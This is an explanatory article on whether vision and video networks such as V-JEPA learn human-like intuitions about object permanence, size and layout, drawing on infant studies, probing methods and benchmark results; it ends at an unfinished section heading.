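# Whether vision and language models learn human-like intuitions about objects, space and scale

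## What these intuitions are, and what it means for a model to have them

People looking at a street take for granted that a cyclist who rides behind a parked van still exists, that a distant car is about as large as a nearby one, and that a photograph of the street shows a three-dimensional scene. Machine learning researchers study whether artificial neural networks learn the same assumptions. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training changes step by step until the program's outputs fit the examples. Programmers don't write these assumptions into most networks, so a network that has them usually learned them from images, video or text. The question matters to engineers, because a robot has to plan around things its camera cannot see, and to psychologists, who have long argued over how much of this knowledge experience alone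 could teach.

### Why seeing needs assumptions

An eye or a camera records a flat projection of a solid scene, and the projection discards depth. The simplest model of the process is a pinhole camera, a dark box with a tiny hole that admits one ray of light from each point of the scene. A ray from the top of an object passes through the hole and lands on the image plane behind it. The object's height and its distance from the hole form one triangle, and the image's height and the focal length (the distance from hole to image plane) form a smaller triangle of the same shape. The ratio of height to base is therefore equal in both, which gives

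image height = focal length × real height / distance.

In a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a car 1.5 m high at a distance of 15 m produces an image 700 × 1.5 / 15 = 70 pixels high. A truck 3 m high at 30 m also produces an image 700 × 3 / 30 = 70 pixels high. We therefore cannot distinguish the two by image height alone, and the same holds for any object twice as large and twice as far away. Film-makers use this ambiguity. The textbook chapter *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective* gives the example of *The Lord of the Rings*, where actors at different distances from the camera appear to stand side by side as hobbit and wizard.

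The ambiguity goes beyond size, because infinitely many arrangements of surfaces could produce the same photograph. Another textbook chapter, *Single-view Geometry*, illustrates this with a picture of a man in a field. The picture could also show a painting on the ground, or several objects floating in the air at the right angles to the lens. Very few of these arrangements are plausible, and a viewer who knows what the world is usually like can discard the rest.

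Suppose that the car and the truck both stand on flat ground and that the camera is level, 1.5 m above it. Their heights can then be worked out from the image. By the same formula, the car's wheels touch the road 70 pixels below the horizon in the image, and the truck's wheels touch it 35 pixels below. *Single-view Geometry* derives the rule that an object's height divided by the camera's height equals the object's height in the image divided by the distance in the image from its base to the horizon. This ratio is 70/70 for the car, which makes it 1.5 m high, and 70/35 for the truck, which makes it 3 m high. The method can give wrong heights if the assumption fails, for example if the truck is on a hill.

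*Occlusion* occurs when one object hides all or part of another behind it, as a mug hides some of the keys on a keyboard. *Object permanence* is the expectation that an object continues to exist while it is out of sight. Someone who shuts a phone in a drawer expects to find it there. *Size constancy* is judging an object's real size as unchanged even though its image grows or shrinks with distance. When a friend walks from 5 m away to 10 m away, the height of their image halves, but they still seem the same size. *Three-dimensional layout* is where the surfaces and objects in a scene lie in depth and relative to one another. A diner has to grasp this layout to reach past a glass for the salt.

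### Infants and the dispute over core knowledge

Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who first studied the origin of object permanence closely, concluded that infants lack it until about nine months, because younger ones don't try to lift a cloth off a toy they have just watched disappear. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) suggested that younger infants might instead fail because they can't yet coordinate two actions, lifting the cloth and then grasping the toy. Babies learn to combine actions in this way at about the same age, so the study used a test that required only looking.

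A *violation-of-expectation test* compares reactions to a possible and an impossible version of the same event. In one such test, twenty-one infants, on average five months and twelve days old, watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge until their interest had dropped by about half. The experimenters then stood a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen swung the full 180 degrees, passing through the place where the box stood, and returned to reveal the box intact. A one-way mirror let the experimenters create this effect by switching unnoticed to a second, empty stage.

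The infants had already tired of the full swing, so a baby who forgot about the box should have preferred the new, shorter swing. Instead, the infants looked longer at the full swing, which was impossible with the box in the way. They did so in all three pairs of trials, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference (p = 0.0004). Baillargeon and colleagues also tested a control group of 22 other infants with the box to one side of the screen's path, so that both swings were possible. This group had no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it in the first pair of trials.

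Looking time is an indirect measure, and critics have offered explanations for it that don't involve knowledge of objects. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, varied both the event infants were familiarised with and the events they saw afterwards, and concluded that preferences for novel and for familiar displays governed how long the infants looked. This is a serious objection to the drawbridge result taken alone, but it has less force against later experiments with no familiarisation phase, in which four-month-olds still looked longer when a wide object disappeared completely behind a narrow screen.

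Infants' early expectations are also selective. In *Origins of knowledge*, Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992) found that young infants' reasoning fits the principles of continuity (an object exists and moves without gaps in space or time) and solidity (two objects cannot occupy the same place at once), but not gravity or inertia. They took this as a sign that development enriches an unchanging core. Spelke and Kinzler (2007) restated this position in *Core Knowledge*, arguing that humans start with a small number of separate systems on which later skills and beliefs build. One of these systems is for inanimate objects and their mechanical interactions. The rival view is that babies learn these regularities by watching and handling things.

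The strongest support for the innate view comes from animals. Spelke (1998), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, describes chicks that spent their first two days with a single hanging triangle that was always fully visible. In a new chamber, they stayed closer to a triangle whose middle was hidden behind another object than to the same visible pieces with nothing in front. Chicks evidently complete a partly hidden shape the first time they see one. The evidence from humans is less clear because infants' responses change with age. Newborns react to an object whose middle is covered as if it were two separate pieces, while four-month-olds react as if it were one. Two-month-olds fall in between, but they also treat it as one object when the display makes its motion easier to detect. Part of what changes may therefore be the ability to see motion, while the knowledge of objects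 is already present. Spelke considers positions between the two extremes the most plausible, and argues that a change in behaviour with age is not enough to infer learning.

Neural networks are relevant to this dispute because an experimenter controls everything they learn from. V-JEPA, a network from Meta, learns by filling in missing parts of ordinary videos. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) report in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that it reacts more strongly to impossible events than to possible ones, and they argue that core knowledge need not be hardwired. If the result stands, it shows that video contains enough information for a general learning method to pick up such regularities. It doesn't settle whether babies acquire them that way, and the chicks clearly did not need to acquire them that way.

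### Behaviour, decoding and use

The infant studies also show that an expectation can appear in one measurement and be missing from another. Six-month-olds look longer when a hidden object seems to have vanished. But Spelke reports that other infants of that age, who had learned to retrieve a toy by pulling a blanket or pressing a button, did so when the cover was transparent and not when it was opaque. They could perform the action, which counts against Baillargeon and colleagues' view that young babies fail to search because they cannot yet combine actions.

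With networks there are more measurements to choose from, because researchers can inspect the internal numbers as well as the output. The list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input, or for part of it, is a *representation*. Any rule that turns those numbers or the outputs into an answer that an experimenter can score is a *readout*. Different readouts support different claims, and three of these are easy to confuse:

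- **The model behaves as if it held an assumption.** Given a video of a ball that rolls behind a screen, it produces the outputs one would expect from a system that took the ball to be still there.
- **The relevant fact can be decoded.** A separate program can work out the hidden ball's position from the model's representations.
- **The model uses the fact.** Its output depends on the part of the representation that carries the ball's position.

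A model can pass a behavioural test without having the intuition being tested. If the impossible videos in a test all contain an abrupt change in the picture, a network that reacts to abrupt changes will pass without object permanence. Decoding has a different weakness, which is that it can recover information the network doesn't use. A network that names animals may carry enough information about shadows for someone to recover the position of the sun, even though the sun's position never affected its labels.

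The standard tool for decoding is the *linear probe*. Researchers freeze the network so that it stops learning, run it on many inputs for which they know the answer, and record its representation *h* of each one. They then fit a weighted sum, *w·h + b*, whose value should indicate the answer, for instance whether the ball is behind the left or the right screen. For a question with several possible answers, they fit one sum per answer and take the largest. They judge the probe by its score on inputs that were not used in the fitting. They use a weak tool because a stronger one could compute the answer itself. The pixels of a photograph already contain whatever anyone can learn from it, so a powerful enough program trained on raw pixels would recover a great deal.

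*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn on its own. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on representations from ELMo, an early language network, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. They also built a *control task*, in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with an extra layer of computation scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The more complex probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe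 and 4.5 for the other.

The choice of control is disputed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that the control task is unlike real language, because it always gives a word such as "love" the same label, whether the word is used as a noun or a verb. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). In work on vision, a control might assign random labels to video backgrounds or apply the same probe to an untrained network. If the probe does about as well on the untrained network, training contributed little that the probe could detect.

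Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the model's representation partway through the computation and let the rest run as usual. For example, while the network processes a video in which the ball is behind the left screen, they may push the numbers in its representation along the direction that the probe associates with "right", or replace them with numbers from a run in which the ball was behind the right screen. If the network now predicts that the ball will emerge on the right, its output depended on what they changed. As a control, they make a random change of the same size, since any large enough disturbance will change the output somehow. A negative result is harder to interpret, because the network may also hold the information somewhere the intervention did not touch.

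### How the networks learn, and what training leaves untested

The networks differ mainly in what they are trained to do. An *image classifier* receives photographs with labels such as "dog" or "bus", and training adjusts its weights to make the correct label more probable. A *masked video predictor* needs no labels. The training program hides parts of a video, an *encoder* turns the visible parts into representations, and a *predictor* uses these to infer what is missing. Some of these networks predict the missing pixels. V-JEPA instead predicts the representations that another encoder computes from the complete video, so it does not have to model every moving leaf on a tree, as Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* explains. A *video generator* learns to produce whole clips, typically by starting from random noise and removing it in steps until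 a plausible video remains. A *language model* learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. A *vision-language model* (VLM) joins a language model to an encoder for images or video, and learns to write text that fits the visual input and the question.

These differences also limit how researchers can test each model. For a predictive network, they can measure *surprise*, the distance between what the network predicted and what it then observed. A VLM answers in text, so Garrido and colleagues showed VLMs pairs of videos and asked which one was impossible. When a predictive network passes and a VLM fails, the cause may be a difference in what they have learned, or it may be that only the VLM had to understand a question.

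A classifier that labels every training photograph correctly may still group things differently from people. A *human-aligned category* is a learned grouping that agrees with people's groupings on new cases as well as on the labelled ones. New cases often involve a *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. Some researchers try to make models flag unfamiliar kinds of input, a task called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Others create shifts on purpose with adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a model errs where people do not.

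Shifts matter here because training doesn't test an assumption that holds throughout the training data. Suppose that every vehicle in a training set is a car 1.5 m high, photographed with a focal length of 700 pixels. A network could then calculate distance exactly by dividing 1,050 (700 × 1.5) by the vehicle's height in pixels, without representing real size. Another network might work out each vehicle's real size first and then apply the pinhole formula. The two would agree on every training picture and on every new picture of such a car. But the first network would place the 3 m truck at 15 m instead of 30 m.

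## A video network's surprise at impossible events

V-JEPA allows a fairly direct test of whether a network can learn object permanence from ordinary video. Meta developed it mainly to recognise actions, and its designers did not program objects, surfaces or gravity into it. To test whether it had still formed expectations about them, Garrido and colleagues adapted the violation-of-expectation test used with babies, measuring the network's prediction error instead of looking time.

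### How V-JEPA learns

Each training example is a clip of 16 frames that lasts about three seconds. The training program cuts it into patches that are 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, so a clip at 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 × 14 × 8 = 1,568 patches. The program then removes several large blocks of patches. Each block covers the same area in every frame, so the network cannot fill the gap by copying what was in the same place a moment earlier.

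From what remains, the network infers the representations of the missing patches, and a second encoder supplies the correct answers from the complete clip. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce

loss = ‖ p(f(visible part)) − f̄(hidden part) ‖₁

where f is the first encoder, p is the predictor and f̄ is the second encoder. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of numbers. If the predictor produces (0.2, 0.5) and the second encoder produces (0.3, 0.1), the distance is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

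The second encoder's weights are a running average of the first encoder's. After each training step, they are set to α times their old values plus (1 − α) times the first encoder's current weights, with α at 0.998 or higher. If training adjusted both encoders freely, they could bring the loss to zero by giving every video the same representation. The slow average helps prevent this.

### From prediction error to a verdict

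For the test, Garrido and colleagues froze the network and gave it new videos. The encoder received a few frames (the context, C frames long), and the predictor inferred the representations of the M frames that followed. The second encoder then processed all C + M frames, and the researchers kept its representations of the last M. Surprise at time t is the distance between the two:

S_t = ‖ p(f(past C frames)) − f̄(next M frames) ‖₁

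They moved this window forward two frames at a time and averaged the result over the whole video. In each matched pair, they counted the video with the higher average as the network's choice of the impossible one, so guessing would be right half the time. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out in one video but not in the other. If the predicted representations include a ball on the far side of the screen, they will be further from the second encoder's output for the video where no ball comes out than for the video where one does.

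Surprise differs only slightly between possible and impossible events. In the object permanence videos of IntPhys, a set of simulated scenes, average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible events and 0.56 for possible ones. Scores varied more than that within each group (standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.016) because some scenes are harder to predict than others. Comparing paired videos removes most of this variation, since the two videos in a pair differ only in the violation. Garrido and colleagues found that a video's highest surprise worked better than its average for judging videos individually.

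### Scores on three benchmarks

The flagship V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. IntPhys and GRASP both use simulated scenes, but GRASP covers more physical properties. InfLevel-lab uses real footage.

To examine individual properties, Garrido and colleagues trained five copies of a smaller V-JEPA on tutorial videos and compared them with 20 untrained networks. This is more informative than comparing them with chance accuracy of 50%, because a benchmark may contain accidental cues that even untrained networks respond to. The table lists the properties on which training made a significant difference, with average accuracy in per cent.

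| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| InfLevel-lab | Object permanence | 72.1 | 52.5 |

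On GRASP, training brought no significant gain for colour constancy, solidity or collision (the rule that an object moves when a similar one hits it). Training also brought no significant gain for gravity or solidity on InfLevel-lab, but those two tests require a longer memory than V-JEPA has. They first show, for instance, whether a cup has a bottom, which determines whether the later events are possible. When Garrido and colleagues relabelled the videos as if every cup had a bottom, V-JEPA's scores rose, but so did those of the untrained networks, so part of the gain came from cues unrelated to physics.

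Three other systems scored only slightly above untrained networks. VideoMAEv2 fills in masked video as V-JEPA does, but predicts pixels. Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both VLMs, had to identify the impossible video in text. Qwen2-VL assigned nearly equal probabilities to the two answers. Gemini chose neither video in 10 to 15% of cases, for example answering that both were plausible, and the researchers counted this as an error.

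Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's advantage to predicting in a learned representation space. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) provides some support, reporting similar surprise results for networks trained to match a frozen encoder's representations. But VideoMAEv2 is only one pixel predictor. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), Bordes, Garrido and colleagues later tested Cosmos, a video generator that predicts future frames in a compressed code designed for reconstructing pictures, and it scored 85% on IntPhys. They group Cosmos with the pixel predictors, so its score suggests that a network can do well on these scenes without V-JEPA's kind of training.

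The comparison with people used IntPhys's private test set, which has 3,600 videos per property, and ratings that earlier researchers had collected from online workers. The flagship V-JEPA matched or outperformed people on every property. On object permanence, its error rate was 4.4% when pairs were judged by their highest surprise, compared with 12.5% for people.

V-JEPA's lead over people was smaller on single videos. The error rate here is the chance that a random impossible video scores as less surprising than a random possible one, so guessing gives 50%. When the violation happened behind an occluder, V-JEPA's error was 28.1% for object permanence, and people's was 30.0%. For continuity, the figures were 43.9% and 47.0%, both close to guessing. The smaller V-JEPA's error on the same object permanence test was 47.8%, although it made very few errors when those videos were compared in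 pairs.

### How much depends on the settings and the training data

The reported accuracies are best cases. For each property and model, Garrido and colleagues tried five context lengths and reported the highest score, so they chose the length using the same videos on which they measured accuracy. They did this for every method and defended it as a way of showing the most a model can achieve. On IntPhys, they could avoid choosing a length by taking the lowest surprise across all context lengths at each starting frame. This also removed spikes in surprise caused by possible but unpredictable events, such as an object entering the picture.

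Garrido and colleagues also tried a fixed context of two frames throughout and found only a minor drop for V-JEPA. In a later test, the original V-JEPA did much worse, scoring 50.7% on 2,048 GRASP pairs with two frames of context and 14 to predict. That test appears in *Time-JEPA* (2026), which trains video networks with the help of physical measurements recorded over time. It used the same frame rate and window length as Garrido and colleagues, but may have used a different version of the network. Garrido and colleagues had found that GRASP scores varied most with context length, even for untrained networks, while IntPhys scores were much more stable. The 66% on GRASP is therefore weak evidence.

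The IntPhys result also held despite large changes in training. The tutorial collection, HowTo100M, contains about 15 years of video. V-JEPA still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property when trained on a random 0.1% of it, or 128 hours. A network with 115 million weights scored over 85%. Masking random patches instead of large blocks lowered scores by only about 5 points on IntPhys, compared with about 20 on recognising actions.

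The kind of video mattered more. A network performed almost at chance when trained only on Something-Something-v2, a collection of short clips of actions such as throwing or uncovering something. Training on clips of activities such as playing basketball worked better, and training on the tutorials worked best.

### The harder test

Meta's researchers considered IntPhys nearly solved and released a successor, IntPhys 2, in June 2025. Its 1,416 videos have realistic lighting, detailed backgrounds and, in many scenes, a moving camera. The benchmark tests permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). Objects go out of sight in every scene, often for longer than in the earlier benchmarks.

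Like the original IntPhys, it uses four videos per scene. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick. In two of the videos the ball rolls straight on, which is possible on the clear path and impossible on the blocked one. In the other two it changes course, which is possible only on the blocked path. A network whose surprise depended only on the ball's motion would get one pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50%.

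Bordes and colleagues asked three people to rate each video and took the majority verdict. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the main set of 1,012 videos and on a held-out set of 344, all of which have a moving camera and realistic objects.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main | IntPhys 2, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
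| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

The models' scores on the main set are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings, so they are, if anything, too high. V-JEPA did somewhat better on permanence alone, scoring 63% with fixed cameras and 68% with moving ones, but Bordes and colleagues warn that scores on such small subsets are unreliable.

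They suggest that limited memory is one reason for the drop. V-JEPA 2, the successor that Meta trained on 22 million videos, still processes only a few seconds of video at a time. Garrido compared its memory to a goldfish's in his interview with Quanta Magazine. Camera movement does not explain the drop, because the networks also scored close to chance with a fixed camera.

*Leaderboard*, from Meta's AI research group FAIR, scores new entries on the held-out videos, whose correct answers are private. The human score is 92.4%. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and VLMs in particular have changed a great deal since, so the table's scores are a poor guide to what the newest systems can do.

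### What else raises prediction error

A high prediction error shows only that the network predicted badly. This can happen with an event that breaks no physical law if the past frames don't determine what comes next. The neuroscientist Karl Friston told Quanta Magazine that V-JEPA lacks a proper encoding of uncertainty. The network therefore can't indicate that its prediction is uncertain in such cases.

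*Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) raises a related objection. An object that teleports breaks the laws of physics, but it also produces motion that almost never occurs in natural video, and V-JEPA might respond to the odd motion alone. To separate the two explanations, Hu and colleagues took videos from GRASP and IntPhys and flipped them left to right, turned them upside down or played them backwards. All three changes preserve the statistics of the motion. A possible event remains possible when flipped left to right, but becomes impossible when shown upside down or backwards if it involves gravity or momentum.

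On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise rose for upside-down and reversed videos but not for mirrored ones, as one would expect from a network that had learned about gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, it rose only for the mirrored videos. This is especially odd because V-JEPA's training program mirrors clips at random, which should make a mirrored scene no harder to predict than the original. Hu and colleagues conclude that earlier claims about V-JEPA were too strong. Their conference abstract gives no accuracy figures, so we can't tell how large the effects were.

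The control is also better suited to gravity and inertia than to object permanence, since a ball that persists behind a screen also persists when the video runs backwards. IntPhys videos in which the violation happens behind an occluder are more relevant to permanence. No visible object jumps or vanishes in them, yet the flagship V-JEPA's average surprise picked out the wrong video in only 0.56% of such pairs. This counts against the idea that the model merely detects sudden changes. It might still have learned that things which pass behind an edge usually come out on the other side, without keeping any record of the hidden object. A probe of its representations can test for such a record.

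Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, tested V-JEPA 2 on gravity and solidity with a design that separates how an object moves from whether that movement is possible. They simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or continued to fall. Stopping is possible only on the platform, and continuing to fall only over the opening. The network received the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the rest.

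Across 256 variations of the scene, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether or not anything was there to stop it. This was correct over the opening, where stopping was impossible, but wrong on the platform, where the ball should have stopped. Hristov and colleagues also classified a video as impossible if its error exceeded a fixed threshold. This method wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed normally.

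This casts doubt on some of the high scores in the first table. If the impossible videos in a test of gravity or support mostly show objects that stay up with nothing beneath them, a network could pass because falling is easier to predict than stopping. The experiment used one kind of simulated scene and a different version of V-JEPA, so it doesn't show that this happened on GRASP. The IntPhys result is harder to explain this way, because a network that relied on one kind of motion being easier to predict would fail on half of the pairs in the test's four-video design.

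Prediction error also changed in videos with no impossible event. Hristov and colleagues found that, in a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, repeating a single frame for a whole clip produced a higher average error than the original moving scene, while changing the colours throughout a clip lowered the average error. Robot planners and filters for generated video that use high error as a sign of bad physics would need to account for these effects.

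A network that has learned a physical rule should show surprise where the rule is broken. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked when and where each violation became visible and calculated surprise for those patches alone. For one V-JEPA model early in training, the result from the marked patches differed from the result for the whole picture in 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those 43, the network was right overall but wrong at the violation, so its correct answer came from some other part of the scene.

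Large V-JEPA networks did better on this measure. On continuity, the network trained on two million videos rose from about 68% accuracy for the whole picture to 73% at the violation, while a small network trained on children's head-camera video fell from about 80% to 54%. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that the middle layers of V-JEPA 2's encoder support the surprise test better than the last layers.

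### Whether core knowledge has to be built in

Garrido and colleagues use V-JEPA's scores to argue against hardwired core knowledge. Micha Heilbron, a cognitive scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told Quanta Magazine that he found it compelling that such expectations can be learned at all without innate assumptions. The evidence supports this for object permanence in the simple scenes of IntPhys. But the scores on IntPhys 2 show that what V-JEPA learned does not extend to scenes that people judge easily, so a learner may need something more to reach human competence. That could be built-in knowledge, a longer memory or different experience.

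V-JEPA's strengths also differ from those of young infants, who expect objects to be solid but not to follow gravity or inertia. On GRASP, training helped V-JEPA with gravity and inertia but not with solidity. Garrido and colleagues suggest this is because objects seldom interact in the training videos, or because a learner may have to handle objects to understand how they interact. Either way, a network that learns solidity late or not at all is a poor model of how babies come to understand it so early.

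Its experience was also different. The network that learned from only 128 hours of video processed the equivalent of 30 years of footage by repeating each clip about 2,000 times. Adults also film and edit tutorials to make objects and actions easy to see.

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a V-JEPA on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three children between the ages of 6 and 32 months. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the same as guessing. In the same study, V-JEPA 2 scored 52% and a V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%. These scores are all too close to chance to show whether networks learn more from one kind of video than another. Su and colleagues add that SAYCam contains far less than a child sees and no information about the child's own movements, which may help children learn physics.

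The original IntPhys is better suited to revealing a difference, because V-JEPA can do well on it. Xu and Cai trained a small V-JEPA on BabyView, a larger dataset with about 868 hours of head-camera video from young children. Its accuracy on IntPhys, measured at the time and place of the violation, rose from about 50% before training to around 55% after. The network trained on 128 hours of tutorials had scored over 70% on every property, which might suggest that tutorials are better training data.

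However, the networks differed far more in how much they were trained than in how much video they had. By Xu and Cai's estimate, their network had processed about 1,500 hours of video, counting repeats, and the SAYCam network about 260 hours. Garrido and colleagues' network had processed the equivalent of 30 years. The head-camera networks may have scored poorly because their training stopped too early. To separate the effect of short training from that of the videos, researchers would need to train these networks for as long as Garrido and colleagues' network.

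## What a video network keeps of a hidden object

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examines what V-JEPA 2 infers about a ball while the ball is out of sight, which a high IntPhys score doesn't show. Tracking is easy to confuse with object permanence. A network that tracks a visible ball gets the ball's position from each new frame, but it needs object permanence once the frames stop showing the ball.

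### Comparing a prediction with two possible worlds

Xie and Alanwar drew simple clips in which a ball moves along a horizontal strip at constant speed, with up to four rectangles moving elsewhere in the picture. Each clip has two versions, identical except that at a chosen frame the ball vanishes in one and carries on in the other. From that frame onwards, the researchers removed the strip from the encoder's input, so the network received the same pixels in both cases. The frozen predictor then inferred representations for the missing strip. The frozen encoder also processed both complete versions, which gave reference representations of the strip with and without the ball.

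The researchers call this a *belief probe*. It measures which reference the prediction is closer to at the place where the ball should be. They ran it on 60 scenes and reported the share in which the prediction was closer to the version with the ball. Each patch of video spans two frames, so the probe gives one share for every 0.27 seconds.

A share hides how close the contest was, so Xie and Alanwar also calculated a signed distance:

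e = ( ‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖₁ ) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖₁

Here ẑ is the prediction, and z_present and z_absent are the two references. If the references are 10 units apart and the prediction is 12 units from z_present and 11.7 from z_absent, then e = (11.7 − 12) / 10 = −0.03. A positive value means the prediction is closer to the version with the ball.

Guessing would give a share of 50%, but a network without memory would probably fill the strip with background and score far lower. The probe therefore needs controls. In one, the clip never contains a ball. For tests in which an opaque box closes over the ball and later opens, the control is a box that never held a ball. In the exit control, a ball on the same path leaves the frame just as the strip disappears or the box closes. This control checks whether a network has linked the ball to a particular place or only responds to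 a ball having been in the scene.

### How long a hidden ball lasts

V-JEPA 2 comes in three sizes, ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g, from smallest to largest. The table shows the percentage of scenes read as "present" for ViT-H at each time since the ball was last visible. The last row is a baseline that copies the representation of the last visible frames.

| | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 2.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
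| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Control: no ball, moving test | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stationary ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 25 |
| Control: no ball, stationary test | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Stationary ball, last view copied | 92 | 80 | 98 | 98 | 100 |

For a moving ball, the share of scenes in which the model kept it fell from 92% to zero in a single step. The other two model sizes also lost it within 0.3 seconds, and the ball's size made no difference. A stationary ball requires no extrapolation, yet from 0.53 seconds onwards ViT-H kept it in only 41% of scenes on average, ViT-L in 16% and ViT-g in 13%. Copying the last view would have kept it in 97 to 98% of scenes.

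The collapse looks less complete in the signed distance. For ViT-H and the moving ball, it went from +0.014 to −0.030, a small change that happened to cross zero. The control without a ball scored −0.094, so the prediction was still closer to the ball side than it would have been with no ball. Another measure places the prediction on a line from the empty strip (0) to the strip with the ball (1). The moving ball scored 0.43 after half a second and 0.33 after almost three seconds, while the control stayed near 0.14, so a weak trace of the ball remains throughout the clip. Xie and Alanwar emphasise the yes-or-no result because a program reading the prediction would get that result, but they say it is an open question which measure counts as permanence.

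In a further test, the researchers left the strip visible in the last four frames, with the ball in it. Someone who saw the ball before and after the gap would infer that it had been there throughout. In V-JEPA 2, the later view affected only the adjacent step, where the share rose from 0% to 15%. The predictor seems to fill in the missing region mainly from what is next to it in space and time.

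That habit may come from the test conditions. V-JEPA 2's training hides about 90% of each clip, while the probe hides only one strip. Xie and Alanwar tried to match the training more closely. They hid a block in every frame, showed the ball approaching it for 2.1 seconds, and removed a random 90% of everything outside the ball's approach. ViT-H then kept the moving ball in at least 87% of scenes for 1.1 seconds after it entered the block, compared with 2% in the control after the first step. When the surroundings stayed visible, ViT-H kept the ball in only 52% of scenes after one step. It apparently relied more on earlier frames of the ball when there was less nearby to copy. ViT-L and ViT-g still lost the ball within 0.3 seconds, so the test conditions can't explain the habit in all three networks.

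### Information the predictor doesn't use

A linear probe on the encoder's representations detected a visible ball with 100% accuracy, even when the ball's radius was 4 pixels. After a box had closed over the ball and moved on, a probe on the box's patches still detected whether the ball was inside with 91 to 100% accuracy for the next 3.5 seconds. The encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, including those from before the box closed, so this result shows that the information was available to the predictor but doesn't show that the encoder carries a memory forward in time.

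The predictor made little use of this information. When a moving box opened after half a second, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball than to the one without it in only 5% of scenes. When the box opened after two seconds, this happened in no scenes. Xie and Alanwar then applied the encoder's own probe to the predictor's output, in case their distance measure was at fault. The probe detected the ball in 2% of scenes after 0.53 seconds and in none later.

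A new probe trained on the predictor's output distinguished these scenes from the controls almost perfectly. The output therefore contains some information about the ball, but not in the form the encoder uses for a ball at that location. If the researchers had reported only the new probe's result, V-JEPA 2 would have seemed to remember the ball.

Xie and Alanwar also tested two other kinds of video model, VideoMAE and Cosmos. VideoMAE, the predecessor of VideoMAEv2, lost the ball quickly even without a box. Its large version kept the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, and the smaller versions kept no ball at all. For Cosmos, the researchers used boxes and compared the probabilities it gave to a ball and to an empty box when the box opened. They expressed the difference in nats (units of natural logarithm) and subtracted the same difference for the exit control. When the box had stayed still for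 about one second, the result was +20.7 nats and favoured the ball in 97% of scenes. When the box had moved, the result was −2.7 nats and favoured the ball in only 53% of scenes.

Without the exit control, the moving box's score of +20.1 nats, measured against a box that never held a ball, would have looked like evidence of memory. But Cosmos gave a ball in the box about the same boost when the ball had left the picture. It predicted a ball somewhere in the scene without tying it to the box. The researchers ran Cosmos below its training resolution and on only 30 scenes per condition, so the difference between moving and stationary boxes is more reliable than the individual values.

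### A coin in a closing hand

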